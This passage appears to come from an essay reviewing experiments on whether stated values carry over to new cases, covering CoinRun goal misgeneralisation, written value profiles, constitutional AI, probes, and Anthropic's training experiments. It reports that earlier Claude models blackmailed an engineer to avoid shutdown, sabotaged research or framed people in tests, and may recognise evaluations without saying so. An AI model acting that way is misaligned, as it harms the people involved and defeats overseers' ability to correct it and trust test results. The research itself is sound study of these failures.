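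The norms could also be bad. Klingefjord and colleagues warn that models aligned only with their operators' intentions would wage wars or create addictive products if told to, and a role would offer no better protection if the operators alone had written its norms. Huckleberry Finn's neighbours had a clear norm that anyone who met a man escaping from slavery, as Huck met Jim, should turn him in. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors could object that Jim never agreed to this norm, since they require the agreement of all relevant stakeholders. But the neighbours would have denied that Jim was a relevant stakeholder.

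## Experiments on whether stated values carry over to new cases

Ana and Ben illustrate why a system might need to know what people care about, but they and their scores are invented. Researchers have also tested real systems on cases that differ from their training. Such tests could show that written values improve a system's predictions or behaviour, that the system has formed an internal representation of those values, or that people would endorse the conclusions it reaches on their behalf. Showing one of these doesn't establish the others. For example, a system could predict that Ben will refuse every plane ticket without representing his wish to be cured.

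### A coin at the end of the level

Stated values are supposed to solve a problem that shows up clearly in CoinRun, a video game in which agents learned to go right instead of going for the coin. In the original experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an agent 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put it in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but usually ran to the end of the level without collecting the coin.

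The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "run right" had earned the same points in every training level. *CoinRun* (2023) tested whether an agent trained this way ever aims for the coin, comparing it with a program that moves right by choosing at random between running, jumping and going down. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, plausibly because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

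In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned points. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It behaved as if keys were valuable in themselves. A system that had stored that keys are only for opening chests could have avoided this.

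The CoinRun agent did have a component that looks like a separate record of what is valuable. Its *critic* estimates how many points a situation will lead to, and its *actor* learns to choose moves that the critic rates highly. The critic gave its highest scores to places next to the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to the scores. Yet when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times, leaving the spot that the critic scored highest. Anyone who used the critic's scores to predict where the agent would go would have been wrong. Inspecting a separate component for values therefore helps predict what a system will do in a new situation only if the system's behaviour still depends on that component there.

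In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels placed it randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Neither agent had to be told that the coin was the goal. But the researchers could correct the training levels only because they already knew which two goals the agent might confuse. With people's values, we often don't know which examples are missing.

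### Describing a person in words

To compare values with choices directly, we can give one system a description of a person's values, give another her past choices, and see which predicts her better. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, did roughly this:

1. A language model reads some of a person's ratings, such as her answers to an opinion survey, and writes a list of values and beliefs that might explain them. This is her *value profile*.
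2. A second model reads the profile and predicts ratings that the first model hasn't seen.
3. For comparison, the researchers train other copies of the second model with the raw ratings, with demographic facts, or with no information about the person.

They trained these models on half of the raters, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits. The table gives the percentage of ratings that the models predicted correctly on the four larger datasets. Two smaller datasets gave noisier results.

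| What people rated | No information | Demographics | Written profile | Raw ratings | Information the profile kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion questions | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 76% |
| Toxic conversations | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 71% |
| Moral judgements | 59.2 | – | 77.3 | 77.9 | 94% |

The last column is based on the model's loss, a finer measure than the number of correct guesses. For each rating, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. On the opinion questions, the average loss was 0.987 with no information, 0.870 with a profile and 0.829 with up to 32 raw ratings. The profile therefore kept (0.987 − 0.870) / (0.987 − 0.829), or about 74%, of the useful information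 in the ratings.

Raw choices beat written values in all four datasets. The gap in accuracy is small, and a page of text is much easier to check than a table of ratings. But the profile drew on more information, which the results table doesn't show. Each person had answered about 73 opinion questions, and the first model read about half of those answers on average before writing the profile. The second model did as well with eight raw answers as with the profile.

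Another result suggests that an accurate statement of a value can predict verdicts better than many examples of its use. In the dataset of moral judgements, each "rater" is a single value, right or duty rather than a person, and the ratings are the verdicts it supports on various actions. When the researchers gave the second model the true value in words, it predicted 80.1% of verdicts correctly, against 77.9% with 32 examples. However, it is much easier to state a value accurately when the rater is that value than when the rater is a person, because no one can look up the true values behind a person's survey answers.

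The test questions also came from the same surveys as the training questions. A model that uses someone's views on taxes to predict her views on welfare is interpolating between familiar cases. Predicting Ana's reaction to a plane without emissions is harder, because every earlier plane polluted. Stated values should help most in cases like hers, so the narrow win for raw ratings doesn't refute the claim.

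Some of the profiles contain things that hardly anyone would call values. One description of people who rated conversations for toxicity includes "Lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity". Another lists "Inconsistency in application of criteria". These items may well help predict a person's ratings, but they describe that person's blind spots and mistakes, and an AI that extrapolated from them would carry the mistakes into new cases. They appear partly because the instructions to the first model called for an exhaustive list and allowed it to speculate.

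A profile can also predict someone's ratings well without being specific to her. The researchers chose eight profiles for each dataset and assigned each test rater the one that best fitted her earlier ratings. For toxicity, these shared profiles predicted 76.9% of ratings correctly, compared with 75.7% for profiles written for each individual.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) gives a more direct reason not to treat a description that predicts someone's choices as the truth about them. Two language models inferred written principles from the same set of people's choices between chatbot answers. One model's principles were about understanding the user's feelings and relationships, while the other's were more about inviting elaboration, avoiding repetition and giving practical advice. The two lists predicted other choices almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%.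 As with Pac-Man's moves, the data didn't show which explanation was right. The lists could conflict on a new case even though they agree on most old ones.

Some recommendation systems test whether stated tastes carry over to new items, because they replace a user's history with a written description of what she likes. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) reran one such system on 200 users, asking it to rank an item each user had chosen against 99 others. The best version with written profiles scored 0.542, compared with 0.806 for a model built on past choices and 0.697 for one that recommended the most popular items to everybody. The system seems to have scored poorly because it was trained only on items that people had picked, so it never saw a mismatch between a person and a product. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most earlier studies found written profiles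 about as accurate as other methods, and perhaps better for new users with little history. An advantage for new users makes sense, since a description of someone's tastes is more useful when there are few choices to learn from.

### Teaching a model the reasons

Developers can train a model on written values and watch what it does in unfamiliar situations. In *constitutional AI*, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, then learns from an AI's judgements of which answers follow them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts a test in which the team behind this method used a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better at detecting harmful content than one trained on people's choices between answers. More specific principles gave better control over particular behaviours. One vague principle can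 therefore be useful, but the model has to fill in what "good for humanity" means from its earlier training. We may not find out how it has interpreted the phrase until people are using it.

The AI company Anthropic has run a closer comparison, in which both training sets show the right action but one gives fuller reasons for it. Earlier versions of its model Claude sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, generated about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI resists the temptation. Training on these reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the AI's responses with extra instructions, such as to be honest or to think carefully about the role of AI in the world, and removed the instructions before training. In the new responses the AI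 still acted rightly but reasoned more about ethics, and training on them reduced bad behaviour to about 3%.

They also trained on a quite different dataset, *difficult advice*, in which a person has the ethical problem and the AI only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power company asks how far automatic defences should go without human approval. The AI declines to pick a number, explains why an earlier automatic response that cut off 47,000 customers still matters, and suggests letting the system act alone only where its actions are easy to reverse. Before training, another copy of Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's *constitution*, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to think and behave.

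| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Average rate of bad behaviour in three kinds of test |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of right actions | 15% |
| About 30 million tokens of right actions with fuller reasoning | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of difficult advice | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

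(A token is a word or part of a word.) The fifth row is the best evidence so far that principles can carry over to new cases. The model was trained on conversations in which it gave advice, but it was tested on tasks in which it controlled tools and had an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sixth row suggests that training on conversations about dilemmas achieves little by itself, since almost all of the improvement depended on bringing the answers into line with written principles.

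Training on near copies of the tests carried over less well. It lowered the rate of bad behaviour in those tests, but not on a broader set of automated checks. Kutasov and colleagues report a similar pattern in two released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such copies, hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments in the table.

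The experiment does not show that reasons account for all of the improvement. The plainer stories also contained some reasons. In one, the AI refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. So the experiment compares less reasoning with more, rather than actions alone with actions plus reasons. The most effective extra instructions also told the AI to be open, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans, and a model that learns to value those things will blackmail people less. The improvement could therefore come from better reasons rather than more of them. The researchers tried several sets of instructions and the best one produced the 3%, so the choice of reasons seems to matter. They repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 stories in each set and got similar results, which rules out the number of stories as the explanation but not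 their length or quality.

Variety in training may also explain part of the result, as it did in CoinRun. In a separate experiment, the researchers added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary training conversations about harmful requests. The additions taught the model no new principles, but its behaviour in the tests improved faster.

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic finished the first stage of training these models before it published the blackmail scenario, so they can't have learned about it at that stage. But they could still recognise an artificial setup without mentioning it in their answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) looks for this unstated recognition with ten *linear probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. If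 training on ethical reasoning also makes a model better at recognising ethical tests, its test scores will improve more than its behaviour elsewhere. The advice experiment doesn't rule this out. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

Other experiments tested models trained on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With enough of this material, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The comparison was with models trained without it, so the result doesn't show that training on written values works better than training on an equal amount of well-chosen behaviour.

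*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about whichever principles they are given. These models did better than models trained with constitutional AI on principles and subjects that were not in their training. Both groups had written principles, so the result concerns how models use them. It fits the finding from the advice data that practice in applying principles matters a good deal.

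### Looking for values inside the model

A model that behaves well in new cases may have learned something we could reasonably call a value, or it may have learned many separate habits that happen to agree. Kutasov and colleagues argue that their models were "somewhat internalizing" the constitution, because models that recalled more of the document also gave better answers to open questions about it and blackmailed less often. These are all measures of behaviour, though, and more training could have improved each of the three separately. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, so a model may learn which values the constitution describes without adopting them as its own.

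*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) also infers what is inside a model from its behaviour. The researchers gave a model extra training on compassion towards animals, then trained one copy on computer code and another on general instructions, all in English. The copy trained on code kept more of the compassion in every language they tested, but it did better at general moral reasoning only in English. They suggest that the model had encoded compassion more deeply. This is a reasonable guess, because a habit tied to English phrases should not carry over to Hindi, but they didn't locate the compassion inside the model.

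Probes test a model's internal representations more directly. In *GYROval* (2026), probes distinguished the two ends of two value scales, from obedient to emancipative and from sacred to secular, with accuracies from 68.3% to 96.7%. Always guessing the more common label would have scored between 51.7% and 90.0%, so these figures are less impressive than they look. For example, if 54 of 60 items have the same label, a probe that gets 58 right beats this strategy by only four items. According to *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a successful probe may also be picking up surface features of the wording or something it has memorised. And a model could represent the difference between sacred and secular values perfectly without using it to make decisions.

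We could also ask a model what its principles are. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that the principles they report match what they do. The training used 756 requests from eight categories, and the match also improved in two held-out categories. This would be useful to an auditor, but training can also produce a match by changing the report instead of the behaviour. A model that behaved badly and described its behaviour accurately would count as consistent.

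A value profile is a text that anybody can read, so we don't need a probe. It is harder to tell whether the predictions depend on what the text means. Sorensen and colleagues showed a language model two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked which went together. In one example, the first profile put the collective good first and the second prioritized individual liberty, and the predictions were about whether refusing a vaccine is immoral. The model matched profiles to predictions correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers had made the task easier by picking pairs of profiles with very different predictions, but the wording of a profile clearly affects the predictions.

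A similar test on a trained model would change its internal representation of a value and nothing else. If weakening its representation of honesty made it lie in situations its training never covered, but did not affect its kindness or its arithmetic, that would be good evidence that one representation guides its behaviour across cases. The studies of Claude and of animal compassion don't include this test, so they leave open whether the improvement came from a representation of values or from better habits.

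### Whether anyone would agree

A value profile is scored on how well it predicts the ratings people gave. That is the wrong test of an extrapolation, which should sometimes depart from what people say now. Suppose the cellist rates conversations for toxicity, and her profile says that she applies her standards inconsistently, which may improve its predictions. If she could edit the profile, she would probably cross out that statement and try to be more consistent. The new profile might predict her old ratings less well, but it would be a better record of what she values and a better guide for an AI acting on her behalf.

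Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles in this way, and compare the process to reflective equilibrium, with the ratings as particular judgements and the profile as a set of principles. They leave it to later work to ask people how well the profiles represent them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses 959 Americans' answers to a questionnaire on Schwartz's values, which avoids guessing their values from their choices. But a person can agree with a questionnaire item without endorsing what an AI concludes from it about a case they have never considered.

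The moral graph trial measured whether people approved of the process and the values it produced, but not whether they approved of decisions in new cases. The experiments on Claude used Anthropic's constitution as the standard. Hardly anyone would object that an AI shouldn't blackmail an engineer, so those tests provide little evidence about disputed cases. The power company's engineer is a better example of a disputed case. She might be grateful that the AI sent her back to her colleagues, or she might think it had avoided the question while her network was under attack.

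A direct test of endorsement would compare two systems, one given a person's written values and the other given only her past choices. Both would recommend what she should do in a situation that is new to her, and she would judge the answers without knowing which system produced them. Some answers should go against her first reaction, because otherwise the test would only measure prediction again. She should also see answers based on a stranger's profile, because people may approve of any advice that sounds thoughtful. If she approved of those just as often, her approval would be weak evidence that the other answers reflected her own values.

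It would help to ask her again some months later, after she has heard the best objections. Even then, the test would cover only conclusions she can follow, so it couldn't settle whether to trust the simulated cellist who asked for a world without music.
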